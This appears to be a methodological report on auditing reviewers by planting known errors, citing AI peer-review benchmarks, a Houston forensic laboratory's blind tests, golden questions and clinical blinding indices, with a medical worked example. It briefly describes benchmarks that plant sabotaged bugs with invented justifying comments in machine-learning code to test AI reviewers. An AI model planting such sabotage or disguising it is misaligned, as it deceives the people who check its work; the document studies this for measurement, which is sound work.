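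Nguyen and colleagues' third question usually requires the altered passage to contradict something else in the paper. This suits their purpose because an AI reviewer that has only the paper needs some way to find the error. The same requirement would be a poor rule for the medical researcher. An answer that recommends 50 mg and then warns against exceeding 20 mg would meet it, but that contradiction is what made the physician suspect a planted error.

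The rule would still tempt her, because she can confirm a contradiction without medical knowledge, whereas only someone who knows the drug can confirm that a yearly potassium test is dangerous for this patient. If she keeps only the errors she can verify herself, her lack of medical knowledge will limit this final selection, and most of the remaining errors will contain contradictions, even if a model with excellent medical knowledge wrote them.

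The number of errors can also give them away. Nguyen and colleagues put a median of 46 into each paper, which would make any human reviewer suspicious. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, split 12 errors among three copies of each paper, four per copy, because they thought a low density of errors was more typical of real papers. They also tested whether AI reviewers were less likely to detect an error when the other errors in the same copy were more severe, and found no measurable effect.

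### How often a generated error is truly an error

For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, one author checked 40 of the inserted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. With a sample this small, the true share of valid errors could be between about 68% and 91%. The papers ranged from genomics to particle physics, so one person would have found some of the errors hard to judge. Nguyen and colleagues say that a larger audit by subject experts is still needed.

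Ebadian and colleagues hired 92 people with graduate training in machine learning to review 210 pairs, with one reviewer per pair. The reviewers judged 166 of the flaws (79%) valid. The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had failed. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the full set is valid (95% interval: 81% to 91%).

In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the method had changed but not that it was clearly worse. Some thought the altered design was a legitimate alternative. One medical example is the five-day course of amoxicillin.

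Invalid planted errors lower a physician's measured catch rate even when he reviews carefully. Suppose 86% of the planted errors are valid, and he catches 80% of those and objects to 10% of the rest. His measured catch rate is 0.86 × 80% + 0.14 × 10%, or about 70%. That is ten points below his rate on the valid errors, because he approved answers that were mostly fine.

An auditor who selects for difficulty makes the problem worse. Ebadian and colleagues grouped the pairs by how many of three strong models chose the original design regardless of which design came first. Among pairs that at least two models got right, reviewers judged 82 of 88 flaws valid, or 93%. Among pairs that no model got right, they judged 52 of 79 valid, or 66%. This is to be expected, since a planted error can go unnoticed because it isn't actually an error. If the medical researcher discards every planted error that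 physicians catch easily and keeps those they miss, she will collect more and more statements that are not wrong.

The same risk applies to errors that experts write. The physicians in the HealthBench study disagreed in more than a fifth of cases, so a second physician might well reject some of the cardiologist's errors. The researcher needs a second opinion whether an expert or a model wrote the errors.

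### Making generated errors harder

The first errors generated for an audit can be too easy to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) worked with the model Claude to plant ten errors in each of ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 types, from statistical mistakes to unsupported claims about causes. The first set was so basic that general-purpose models found nearly all the errors, and it took several rounds to produce better ones.

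Litvak found that he had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. He removed a necessary statistical transformation from one paper and the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure from another. The best AI system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. For one of these, Litvak had deleted the statements that the study was preregistered and that the paper reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either omission.

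Omissions are useful to an auditor because they add no suspicious text, such as strange wording, a contradictory number or an invented tablet. If the researcher deletes the sentence about potassium from the answer on the blood-pressure drug, the physician will notice only if he knows what should be there. The deletion can still leave a trace, for instance if a later sentence refers to "this blood test". The researcher would also need a physician to tell her which omissions matter, since every short answer leaves something out.

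Litvak tested only AI systems, so his result does not show that people would overlook the omissions or fail to recognize them as planted. He also did not check all 100 errors by hand, and he says it is unknown how closely they resemble errors in real papers.

#### Planting errors at several levels of severity

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors fell into four categories and three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error is a small difference between the abstract and the rest of the paper, such as in the second decimal place. A clear one swaps two digits, and a blatant one makes percentages add up to more than 100. Almost all the AI reviewers did better as severity rose. The three strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

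The medical researcher could learn more from grades like these than from a single catch rate. Suppose the physician catches 90% of blatant planted errors, 60% of clear ones and 30% of subtle ones. If she plants equal numbers of each, his catch rate is 60%. If the model's natural errors are 10% blatant, 30% clear and 60% subtle, and he finds them at the same rates, his working detection rate is 0.1 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.6 × 30, or 45%. She could correct for the difference if she knew the mix of natural errors.

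Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their error categories may not reflect natural errors, and that "subtle" errors may not be equally hard to find in mathematics and in citations. The severity labels also describe the errors, not how often people miss them.

Litvak suggests estimating how common each type of natural error is from the share of planted errors of that type that AI systems catch. If they catch only 10%, each natural error of that type that they report would count as ten. He concedes that this fails for types that no system ever catches. The method also assumes that natural errors of a type are as easy to find as planted ones, which an auditor would first need to establish.

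### Whether people can recognize generated errors

*Tampered ML* does not measure recognition, though one of its questions comes close. Ebadian and colleagues asked the reviewers which of the two designs was methodologically sounder before telling them where the flaw was. The reviewers chose the original in 123 of 210 pairs (59%) and the altered design in 73, and marked 14 as unclear.

The reviewers knew that one of the designs had been altered, and the software highlighted every difference between them. A physician in an audit sees only one version of an answer and gets no warning. The question was also about quality, so a reviewer who chose the original may have found the flaw without noticing signs of tampering, and one who chose the altered design may have thought the change was an improvement. Ebadian and colleagues caution that the figure does not measure human performance, because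 the question was mainly meant to engage the reviewers before the reveal and the sample contained many difficult pairs.

In their tests on 896 difficult pairs, two AI models chose correctly more often when the instructions revealed that one design had a deliberate flaw, and improved further when the instructions named the type of flaw. If people respond similarly, a physician who recognizes a planted item and can guess the type of error has both advantages.

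Two other projects did ask people where errors came from. *CORRECT* (2025) concerns systems in which several language models work together on a task. The researchers generated new failures from a small number of real ones and showed expert labelers an equal mix of both. The labelers judged 47.1% of the generated failures to be real, and only 42.3% of the real ones.

The labelers took 52.9% of the planted errors and 57.7% of the real ones to be planted. These shares are r and f in the earlier formula. The difference r − f is about −0.05, so they suspected real errors slightly more often than generated ones. If physicians were this poor at recognizing planted medical errors, recognition would hardly affect the catch rate.

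However, the other figures in *CORRECT* are hard to reconcile with these. The paper reports that 94.4% of the generated failures were judged genuine by at least two of five labelers, and that the labelers were unanimous about 52.9%. If all the percentages describe the same verdicts, labelers must have called generated failures genuine at least 66% of the time, not 47.1%. The paper also gives the number of labelers as both four and five. The result still suggests that the generated failures looked real to the labelers, but r − f could differ from −0.05.

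*Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether annotators could tell a model's imitation of a student's faulty program from a real one. The annotators judged 164 of 196 generated programs (83.7%) to be human work, so r, the share they recognized as generated, was 16.3%. The measure covers only generated programs, so f, the share of real programs they wrongly suspected, is unknown. The difference r − f was at most 0.163, which would mean they suspected no real programs. If they suspected 16.3% of the real programs too, they could not tell the two apart at all.

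The annotators might have done better if they had known what to look for. On average, they rated the generated errors 4.27 for plausibility and the students' real errors 3.78. The generated errors tended to contain a single identifiable misconception. Mistakes in conditions, such as testing for the wrong case, made up 46.4% of them, and mistakes at the boundaries of a range another 21.9%. The students' errors were more varied, and 28.3% fitted none of the named categories.

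Experts' plausibility ratings of planted errors could therefore mislead an auditor. A high rating may mean that an error looks like a textbook example, and if most natural errors are messier, a reviewer can learn to suspect the tidy ones.

#### How a generator's habits could become a signature

A generator that makes every planted error in the same way may repeat itself more than a group of human authors would. Nguyen and colleagues found that when their generator had a choice of passages, it selected 44% of the longest equations but only 22% of the shortest, and it favoured equations later in the paper. When it altered an equation, it changed a sign or another operator in 37% of cases and introduced a computational mistake in only 13%.

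These choices were compared with random selection, not with the errors that scientists make, so nobody knows how unnatural the choices are. But a reviewer who received feedback on a few dozen of the planted errors might start checking the signs in long equations first.

Editing software can leave its own marks. In some of Nguyen and colleagues' papers, the program that located numbers selected only part of a number. When the generator replaced that part, "5 × 10⁻⁶" became "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". A reader can see that this is wrong without knowing any physics. The automatic checks missed these cases, and the author who audited the 40 errors found them by reading.

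The altered designs in *Tampered ML* may have a subtler telltale sign. Some include a plausible reason for the flawed step, which AI judges sometimes repeated as evidence that the design was sound. If a model generating medical errors also gave reasons for them, the planted error would often be the best-defended sentence in the answer. A physician might be persuaded by such reasons at first and later learn to distrust them.

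Planted errors can closely imitate natural ones when the task is narrow. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a program that plants mistakes in written-out multiplications. The researchers modelled these mistakes on ones they had observed, then collected 100 solutions in which a trained model had made its own calculation errors. With enough samples, the program reproduced nearly all of those errors exactly.

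A program that made all possible mistakes equally often would reproduce every natural error, but not at its natural frequency. The researchers therefore also checked how likely the program was to make the exact mistakes that two other models had made. The probability exceeded 15% in 70% of the solutions for Qwen2.5, but in only 30% for gemma-3. So even in arithmetic, a generator that imitates one model's errors well may imitate another's less well. The medical researcher would have to study the errors of the particular model whose answers the physician reviews.

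### Choosing an author

| | The researcher herself | An expert | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Low when the error concerns something only experts know | High, but perhaps closer to a doctor's mistakes than to a model's | High, sometimes higher than for real errors |
| Validity | Reliable only for blatant errors | Good, though other experts may disagree | About 80% to 86% in two human checks of research papers and designs |
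| Cost | Little money, some of her time | Expert time to write each error, and more to check it | Little to generate, but expert time to check |
| Variety | Mostly numbers, names and the word "not" | Limited by one person's time and interests | Many different errors, but often of the same few types |
| Likely signature | Contradictions, impossible details, a change of style | Favourite topics, instructive mistakes | Tidy errors, repeated patterns, editing faults |

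Generated errors save money mainly because checking an error takes less time than inventing one. Suppose, for illustration, that a cardiologist needs 30 minutes to write an error and any physician needs ten to check one. Twenty errors then take ten hours to write and more than three to check. If 82.5% of a model's errors are valid, a physician can check 25 generated errors in a little over four hours and expect to keep about 20. The saving shrinks if a physician has to repair many of them.

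If errors cost less to produce, she could also give each physician a different set. Reviewers could then no longer identify planted answers by comparing the answers they had seen, as they do in the attack that Checco, Bates and Demartini designed.

She could also divide the work. The cardiologist would read a sample of the model's real answers, note the errors, and list the kinds to plant. The model that wrote the answers would insert them, which should avoid a change of style such as "2x a day". A second physician would check the results. This plan addresses most of the weaknesses in the table, but no study here tested it with expert reviewers.

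Ebadian and colleagues could remove most differences of style because a model wrote both versions of each design, including the original, which summarized an experiment in a published paper. The medical researcher could do the same only by having a model rewrite all 400 answers, and the physician would then no longer be checking the answers that patients receive.

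## Hiding planted errors in the ordinary flow of work

A reviewer may still recognize an expertly written error by how it arrives. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a laboratory that mainly serves the city's police, tests its toxicologists with tubes of blood containing a known amount of alcohol. Some analysts recognized these tests because the handwriting on the form was too neat for a police officer. Reviewers can likewise recognize the medical researcher's altered answer if it comes in a file by itself.

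### How the Houston laboratory builds a test case

The laboratory's Quality Division runs the tests. It is separate from the sections that analyse evidence and reports directly to the laboratory's executives. Hundl and colleagues describe how its staff prepare a case:

1. *Study real submissions.* They look at what the police usually send, how they package it, which offences are involved and how officers word their requests.
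2. *Make the evidence.* For a drug case, they may use drugs that the police were about to destroy. For a fingerprint case, they use the prints of staff members, which they have entered in the local database under false names.
3. *Invent the case.* They take a name from a website that generates fake ones and a Houston address from an online map. The police records system supplies a case number from around the date of the supposed offence.
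4. *Submit it through the police property room.* The item gets the same barcode label there as any other evidence.
5. *Request the analysis in a real officer's name.* Several officers have agreed to this. The staff tell the officer afterwards, so that he doesn't reveal the test if an analyst contacts him with a question.
6. *Hide it in the case system.* Since 2017, the laboratory has had software that can conceal from everyone outside the Quality Division which cases are tests.

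The firearms section is a partial exception, because its own managers make the bullets and cartridge cases. By 2018 the laboratory aimed for tests to make up about 5% of each section's monthly cases.

It submitted 973 test cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them in that time and discovered that 51 were tests, or 5.7%. However, 40 of the 901 were firearms examinations in which the examiners knew they were taking part in a special check. Without those, the share is 51/861, or 5.9%, and it varied a good deal between sections:

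| Section | Completed | Discovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12.0% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Fingerprints: finding prints on objects | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Fingerprints: comparing prints | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Forensic biology | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Digital, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 0% |

The smaller sections had too few tests for a reliable comparison. For example, finding none in 16 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%.

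### What gave the test cases away

Drug analysts discovered a larger share of the tests than toxicologists did, and one possible reason is the difference in test materials. The Quality Division could buy tubes of blood that already contained the right amount of alcohol. At first it also bought pure drugs from a supplier, but these did not look like the street drugs Houston's analysts see every day. Here the expertise gap affected the physical materials, because the analysts knew the local drugs better than the people who made the tests did.

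Examiners recognized other planted items by how they were distributed, numbered or documented, rather than by their content. Two drug analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same sample at the same time and noticed that their measurements were almost identical. Several toxicology kits had consecutive case numbers and ended up in the same batch. One fingerprint examiner saw in an item's custody record that the Quality Division had collected it.

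Details of the evidence could also make examiners suspect a test. A firearms examiner thought some fired evidence looked "too clean", and a fingerprint analyst found prints on a crowbar where nobody using one would hold it. Another firearms examiner suspected that a gun was part of a test because it "smelled familiar". She was right, although she had never examined that gun before.

The Quality Division used the discoveries to improve later tests. Its staff began to write more messily or with the other hand, and supervisors gave drug tests to analysts who did not sit next to each other. Some of the 51 discoveries therefore resulted from early mistakes that the laboratory has since corrected.

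### Why analysts may have recognized more than 51

The laboratory counted a test as discovered only when an analyst reported it. A correct report earned a Starbucks gift card, a wrong one cost a dollar, and the analyst had to give reasons. Someone with only a vague suspicion might have kept quiet. An analyst who was gaming the tests would have had a stronger motive to say nothing, because the Quality Division would have removed the telltale sign he relied on, and a gift card would not have made up for that.

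On the other hand, the reward may have led analysts to recognize more tests. Hundl and colleagues write that it made analysts highly aware of the programme. An analyst who receives a gift card also learns that his suspicion was right, which gives him a confirmed example of a test. In an organization without such a reward, analysts might recognize fewer tests and report a smaller share of those they recognize.

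Hundl and colleagues do not report how often analysts mistook real cases for tests, but it did happen. *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), an Undark magazine article about the laboratory's firearms tests, reports that some analysts paid the dollar they owed for a wrong guess. Without the number of these mistakes, nobody can calculate r − f, the difference that determines how far recognition distorts a catch rate.

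In Houston the distortion would have been hard to see anyway, because analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily and so could not have scored higher on the tests they recognized. But "satisfactory" was a lenient standard in some sections. An analyst who found no fingerprints on an object still passed if he had used the right sequence of techniques.

The answer key was also wrong at least once. An analyst reported methamphetamine and cocaine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The Quality Division had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

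### How to read 40.3% inconclusive answers

*Blind testing in firearms* reports on 51 test cases from December 2015 to June 2021. Examiners compared bullets or cartridge cases under a microscope to decide whether the same gun had fired them. They could answer yes, no, or inconclusive. From mid-2018 the laboratory aimed to submit one test case a month, about 5% of the section's casework.

The laboratory made many of the comparisons hard on purpose. It used Glock pistols, which leave poor marks on bullets, and pairs of guns with the same manufactured features. Examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one, but they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of 558 results, or 40.3%. (The 558 include 29 items, mostly fragments, that were unfit for comparison. Without them, the share is 42.5%.)

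The laboratory does not count inconclusive answers as errors. A damaged bullet may not carry enough information, and an examiner who had to say yes or no would sometimes be wrong. That is a fair reason, but the policy also means that an overcautious examiner can never fail. Maria Cuellar, a statistician whom Undark interviewed, objects that a student who wrote "inconclusive" in an exam would not get credit for it. The laboratory could settle some of this dispute by recording beforehand which comparisons a good examiner should be able to decide. The managers who made the test items usually had an opinion about this but did not consistently write it down.

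The 40.3% figure also doesn't show how often examiners are undecided in ordinary work. *Blind testing in firearms* warns of this because the items were deliberately difficult. The paper also counts every comparison separately, so one distorted bullet can produce several inconclusive answers. The rate was 61.8% for bullets and 21.5% for cartridge cases, so a test with four cartridge cases for every bullet would have had a rate of about 30%. Examiners were undecided in 74% of comparisons where different guns had fired the items, against 31% where the same gun had. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) recommends against summarizing its own results by overall rates because the rates vary so much with such factors.

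The results also reflect the work of pairs of examiners, because a second examiner checked every conclusion, usually after seeing the first one's. Scurich and Albright discuss a study in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. If a second physician checks the first one's verdicts, the medical researcher will likewise be measuring the pair.

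#### Whether recognition made examiners more cautious

*Blind testing in firearms* describes the examiners as "truly blind", although they had discovered three of the first 25 tests. *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), whose authors include the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and the laboratory's head, Peter Stout, reanalyses the laboratory's data to take such discoveries into account. According to Undark, they found that three of 11 examiners had recognized test cases, and that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they recognized one.

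This is the opposite of what happened in the blood lead tests described earlier, where laboratories did better when they knew about the test. The firearms examiners may have wanted to avoid a mistake, and "inconclusive" was a safe answer. A physician who can mark an answer "unsure" has the same safe option. If the researcher counts "unsure" as a miss, the physician's measured catch rate could be too low when he recognizes the test.

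The finding is provisional. The number of examiners is small, as Stout acknowledges, and the laboratory did not randomize which tests they would recognize, so whatever made an item look like a test might also have made it harder to judge. Other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal's editor told Undark that the journal had opened an investigation after hearing concerns about the paper.

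### Hiding planted errors among a model's answers

Text is easier to disguise than a gun, because the same program can process every answer. The researcher can draw answers at random from those the physician would have reviewed anyway and plant her errors in them. The planted items will then match the rest in topic and length on average, and she won't have to judge what a typical answer looks like. If she picks answers that contain convenient numbers, too many of her planted items will be about doses. Some answers will have no suitable place for an error, and leaving them out can skew the selection, so she should still compare the topics and lengths of the planted and unplanted answers before she sends the batch.

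She should make the changes before the export program runs. The program can then number, format and deliver all 400 answers together, so the planted ones will have the same punctuation and arrival time as the others. She should keep the edit history and the list of planted errors where the physician cannot open them. Anyone he might ask about an answer also needs a reply ready, as the police officers in Houston had.

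After the review, she has to undo the alterations. Each altered answer replaced a real one that still needs reviewing, and the altered text must not reach a patient or the data used to train the next model. The Houston laboratory runs a careful programme, but it accidentally uploaded two DNA profiles from its test cases to CODIS, the national DNA database, according to minutes of the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025).

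#### Varying the number of errors

Suppose the physician receives 20 answers at a time, and exactly one always contains a planted error. If he finds it in the fifth answer, he knows that the remaining 15 are not tests. The researcher can prevent this by giving each answer an independent 5% chance of containing a planted error. If the physician then finds one in the fifth answer, there is still a 54% chance that at least one of the remaining 15 contains another (1 − 0.95¹⁵). About 36% of the batches will contain no planted error.

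The drawback is that she no longer controls how many errors she plants. In 400 answers she will still plant 20 on average, but the number will usually be between 11 and 29, so her estimate of the catch rate will be less precise in some months than in others.

#### Retiring used errors

No physician should see the same planted error twice. Ideally, no two physicians should see the same one either, because they could compare notes. But new errors take expert time to check. With six physicians and 20 planted errors each per month, the researcher would need 1,440 errors a year. If a model generates them, 82.5% are valid, and a physician takes ten minutes to check each one, the checking would take about 291 hours a year. Giving all six physicians the same 20 errors each month would cut this to about 48 hours but make it easy for them to compare notes.

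She could give each error to two physicians who rarely meet, and retire it once both have seen it. She should also retire any error she has discussed with a reviewer. Houston's fingerprint managers have a similar problem because the database has only a few false identities. They assign most comparison cases themselves so that no examiner keeps seeing the same false identity.

#### Delaying feedback

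The researcher could withhold feedback until she has retired the whole set of planted errors, so that it doesn't teach the physician what they look like, but this also delays correcting gaps in his knowledge. Suppose the physician misses a planted error because he does not know that a drug raises potassium, and the model makes the same mistake five times a month. If feedback comes every three months, he could approve as many as 15 more dangerous answers before anyone corrects him.

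Airports make the opposite trade-off and give screeners immediate feedback. But a language model's errors are far more common than real weapons at airports, so the physician can learn from real errors. The researcher could give him a set of cases, openly labeled as training, that covers the same medical topics as her planted errors but has none of the features that identify those errors as planted.

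She could also make the feedback less revealing. If a senior physician rereads some real answers and reports missed errors in the same kind of message, a message about answer 212 no longer proves that somebody planted the error. This takes more of an expert's time, but it also corrects mistakes that the researcher would never have thought to plant.

Hundl and colleagues suggest, from the Houston laboratory's experience, that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff. Altering text takes less effort than preparing blood and bullets, but keeping track of which errors each reviewer has seen takes time in either case.

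### Real answers with known errors

The researcher could avoid most of the disguise by using unaltered answers that a panel of physicians has already checked.

Liu and colleagues offer the most developed account of how to use such items, which they call golden questions. Part of their argument is a *principal-agent model*, which economists use when one party pays another whose effort it cannot observe. The company first announces a base payment and a bonus. The annotator gets the bonus if his answers to n golden questions suggest that his commitment level, θ, is high enough. Knowing these terms, he chooses the θ that maximizes the value of his pay minus the cost of his effort.

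The company does somewhat worse than it would if it could set θ itself. Liu and colleagues prove that, with the kind of contract described above, this loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(n log n) as n grows. They also show that even the best contracts cannot, in general, reduce the randomness in who gets the bonus any faster than this. The chance of an undeserved failure would fall exponentially if an annotator's effort never changed, but a real annotator responds to a more precise test by cutting his safety margin.

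To see how this works, suppose that each golden question gives a score that varies around θ with a standard deviation of 1, and that he passes if his average score is above a threshold τ. Suppose also that the bonus is worth exactly what it would cost him to raise θ by one unit. He adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds to his expected bonus, which happens when

√n × φ(√n(θ − τ)) = 1,

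where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. With 20 golden questions, he stops 0.24 above the threshold and fails 14% of the time. If he kept the same margin with 100 questions, he would fail only 0.8% of the time. But he does better for himself by reducing it to 0.17, and he then fails 4.8% of the time. The company can raise the threshold to keep his effort where it wants it, but the failure rate stays at 4.8%.

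More golden questions therefore help less than ordinary statistics would suggest.

#### How to choose golden questions

Liu and colleagues draw two criteria from the model. Golden questions should share the format and distribution of the rest of the work, as mentioned earlier, and their answers should be certain.

Certainty matters because a question without a clear answer reveals little about an annotator's effort. If careful annotators choose response A 98% of the time, they differ by 48 points from someone tossing a coin, who chooses it 50% of the time. If they choose A only 60% of the time, the difference is 10 points, and the company needs roughly 23 times as many questions, or (48/10)², to tell a careful annotator from a coin-tosser.

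Liu and colleagues' algorithm ranks pairs of responses by a reward model's certainty and takes the top n. It measures certainty as |p − 1/2|, where p is the estimated probability that people will prefer the first response. The certainty is 0.47 if p is 0.97, but 0.05 if p is 0.55. They suggest that human experts could then filter the selection.

In their experiment with 90 crowd workers, each worker chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were checks. Among the 45 workers who got golden questions, those who answered both correctly were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, and those who missed at least one were right on 81.1%, a gap of 11.1 points. Among the 45 who got instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7 points. With so few workers and only seven ordinary pairs each, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

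The ordinary pairs also had unusually clear answers. To score the workers reliably, the researchers used only pairs in which a reward model assigned a probability above 0.9 to the response people had preferred. For the golden questions, that probability was above 0.9999. The experiment therefore shows how well performance on very clear questions predicts performance on fairly clear ones, but not whether it predicts performance on hard ones.

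#### Whether certain answers are too easy

Using real items removes the signs of insertion but does not make the test representative, because errors that every expert agrees on are often easy to see. Suppose that 30% of a model's errors are undisputed and the physician finds 85% of them, but he finds only 45% of the other 70%, which are subtler. His detection rate in ordinary work is 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 45, or 57%, but a test made up only of undisputed errors would put it at 85%.

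Certainty is also rare in medicine. If the researcher's panel disagreed as often as the HealthBench physicians did, dropping the disputed answers would remove more than a fifth of her material, and probably the part where a careful reader is most useful. She could keep some of the disputed answers and score them differently. If four of five panel members flagged each of 20 answers, a careful physician should flag about 16 of them. She would learn little from any single verdict, but a physician who flags only three is probably either not reading closely or using a different standard.

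A crowd worker who doesn't care may pick responses at random, but a physician who skims will more likely approve everything. He would approve correct golden answers anyway, so the researcher needs ones that contain errors. If one answer in ten contains an error, a panel has to read about 200 answers to find 20 with errors. With three physicians each spending five minutes per answer, that takes 50 hours. Checking enough generated errors to get 20 takes a little over four hours. The panel will also miss some errors, likely the ones that are hardest to spot.

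Once she has paid for such a set, she will want to reuse it, which again raises the risk that reviewers will recognize the answers. If the company replaces its language model, golden answers from the old one may also differ from the rest in length or tone, and she would have to retire them even if no reviewer had seen them.

### What reviewers should know about the tests

Reviewers can agree to be tested without knowing which items are tests. Liu and colleagues told workers that their bonus depended on an attention check that looked like the other questions. Houston's analysts also know that any case might be a test.

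Before the physician accepts the work, the medical researcher could tell him that some answers will contain errors she has planted. She should explain how she will use the results and how she keeps altered answers away from patients. She need not say how many errors she planted, since he could check less carefully once he had found them all.

Announcing the audit may make the reviewer more careful. If he is more careful in all his work, the measurement is still valid, because his detection rate in ordinary work rises too. But if the auditor announces an audit just for March, she will learn only how carefully he works in March.

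Telling the physician about the test also makes her planted errors easier for him to recognize, as the pilot run with radiology reports suggested, so an announced test needs better concealment than a secret one. But a physician who discovers a secret test may stop trusting the company, and he may tell the other reviewers.

Reviewers can also benefit from the tests. Houston's firearms examiners can cite their results when they testify in court, and physicians could show theirs to the next company that hires them. Physicians would first need a way to contest a miss, because a reviewer whose answer differs from the expected one can be right, as was the analyst who found methamphetamine in the cocaine.

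## Checking whether reviewers can tell planted items from real ones

The researcher can't judge for herself how well she has hidden her planted errors, because the physician may notice things that she doesn't. The Houston laboratory learned that analysts had recognized a test only when they reported it. The researcher could ask other experts to guess which errors are planted, or train a program to tell planted errors from real ones. She could also see how the physician treats correct answers that look planted, or compare how often he catches planted errors and real ones.

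### Asking other experts to guess

In a guessing test, the researcher mixes planted items with real ones that contain natural errors and asks experts to label each item "planted", "real" or "unsure". The experts should know as much medicine as the physician and have read as many of the model's answers, but they should not be reviewers in the audit.

Clinical trials use a similar test. Participants in a blinded trial don't know whether they are receiving the treatment or a placebo, and researchers sometimes ask them to guess. Bang, Ni and Davis (2004) proposed a *blinding index* to summarize the guesses in each group:

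index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / (all answers, including "don't know")

The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance. Suppose the experts see 40 planted items. They call 22 planted and 10 real, and are unsure about 8. The index is then (22 − 10)/40, or 0.30.

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list 0.2 and 0.3 as ad hoc limits below which blinding counts as successful. They also use an example to show why one group's index isn't enough to establish whether patients could tell real treatment from sham. In an acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that they had, so their index was 1. But 19 of the 21 patients who received a sham version also guessed that theirs was real.

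The researcher therefore needs the guesses about real items too, which *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* does not report. Suppose the experts call 12 of 40 real items planted. The estimate of r, the probability that a reviewer takes a planted error for a plant, is 22/40, or 0.55. The estimate of f, the same probability for a natural error, is 12/40, or 0.30. The difference r − f is 0.25, and its standard error is

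√(0.55 × 0.45/40 + 0.30 × 0.70/40) ≈ 0.107.

The 95% interval is 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.107, or roughly 0.04 to 0.46. If the physician finds 55 percentage points more errors in answers he suspects, as the gamer did, recognition could add 2 to 25 points to his catch rate. To narrow the interval to 0.05 on either side, she would need about 700 items of each kind. Smaller sets are easier to assemble, and *An automated toolbox for microcalcification cluster modeling for mammographic imaging* describes a test in which two radiologists judged 40 real and 40 simulated cases. The interval calculation treats its 80 labels as independent. If they all come from one expert, they show how well that person guesses, and another expert might do much better.

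#### What to do with "unsure"

The number of "unsure" answers depends partly on the instructions. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that researchers can get more of them by telling people to answer "unsure" unless they are quite sure. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* discusses the concern that some people may also answer "unsure" out of caution when they do have a suspicion.

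One way to check whether undecided reviewers can tell planted items from real ones is to ask them to guess anyway. Researchers did this with undecided participants in a trial of cholesterol-lowering statins that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed. Of the 165 taking a statin, 79 (48%) guessed that they were taking one, as did 36 of the 81 (44%) taking a placebo. These similar shares suggest that the undecided participants had little hidden knowledge of which they were taking.

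In an audit, a slight suspicion may be enough to make a physician look harder. If the researcher counts "unsure" as suspicion, r rises from 0.55 to 0.75. If the experts were also unsure about 8 real items, f rises to 0.50 and the difference between r and f stays at 0.25. If they were unsure about no real items, f stays at 0.30 and the difference rises to 0.45. She should report the difference both with and without "unsure" counted as suspicion.

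#### What published guessing tests found

Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel (2018), in *Wronging a Right*, trained a program to put grammatical mistakes into English sentences. One person then tried to pick out 50 generated sentences mixed with 50 that contained learners' real mistakes. The researchers ran this test three times, using a different method each time to choose the program's words. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 people with Python experience gave 377 labels to real and generated software bugs.

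Two other tests used medical images. In *Validation of a Low Dose Simulation Technique for Computed Tomography Images*, four radiologists judged 640 images, half of them altered to look as if the scanner had used less radiation. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports on a study in which the whole image was artificial. The published figures give these estimates:

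| Items | r | f | r − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasewa and colleagues, always choosing the likeliest word | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Kasewa and colleagues, choosing words partly at random | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Kasewa and colleagues, comparing whole sentences | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| *SWE-Synth* | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Simulated low-dose scans | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| AI-generated medical images | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

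The difference is small for errors in text and code, which is encouraging for an auditor who generates errors with a program. But the tests included no physicians reading medical answers and no errors written by laypeople. The only large difference is for images that were entirely artificial, whereas an altered answer is mostly real.

An average can also hide a few obvious plants. In the first of the three grammar tests, the judge labeled only 16 sentences as generated and was right about 13 of them. Some of the generated sentences were recognizable, but most went undetected. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine learning code, rates them for realism from 1 to 5. Bugs rated 1 are open sabotage with an invented comment to justify it, and those rated 4 or 5 look like honest mistakes. If a quarter of the researcher's planted errors were as obvious as the sabotage and the rest were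 indistinguishable from real ones, r − f could be 0.25 even though most of her errors needed no repair. She should ask the experts for their reasons, replace the items they recognized, and test the new set on different experts.

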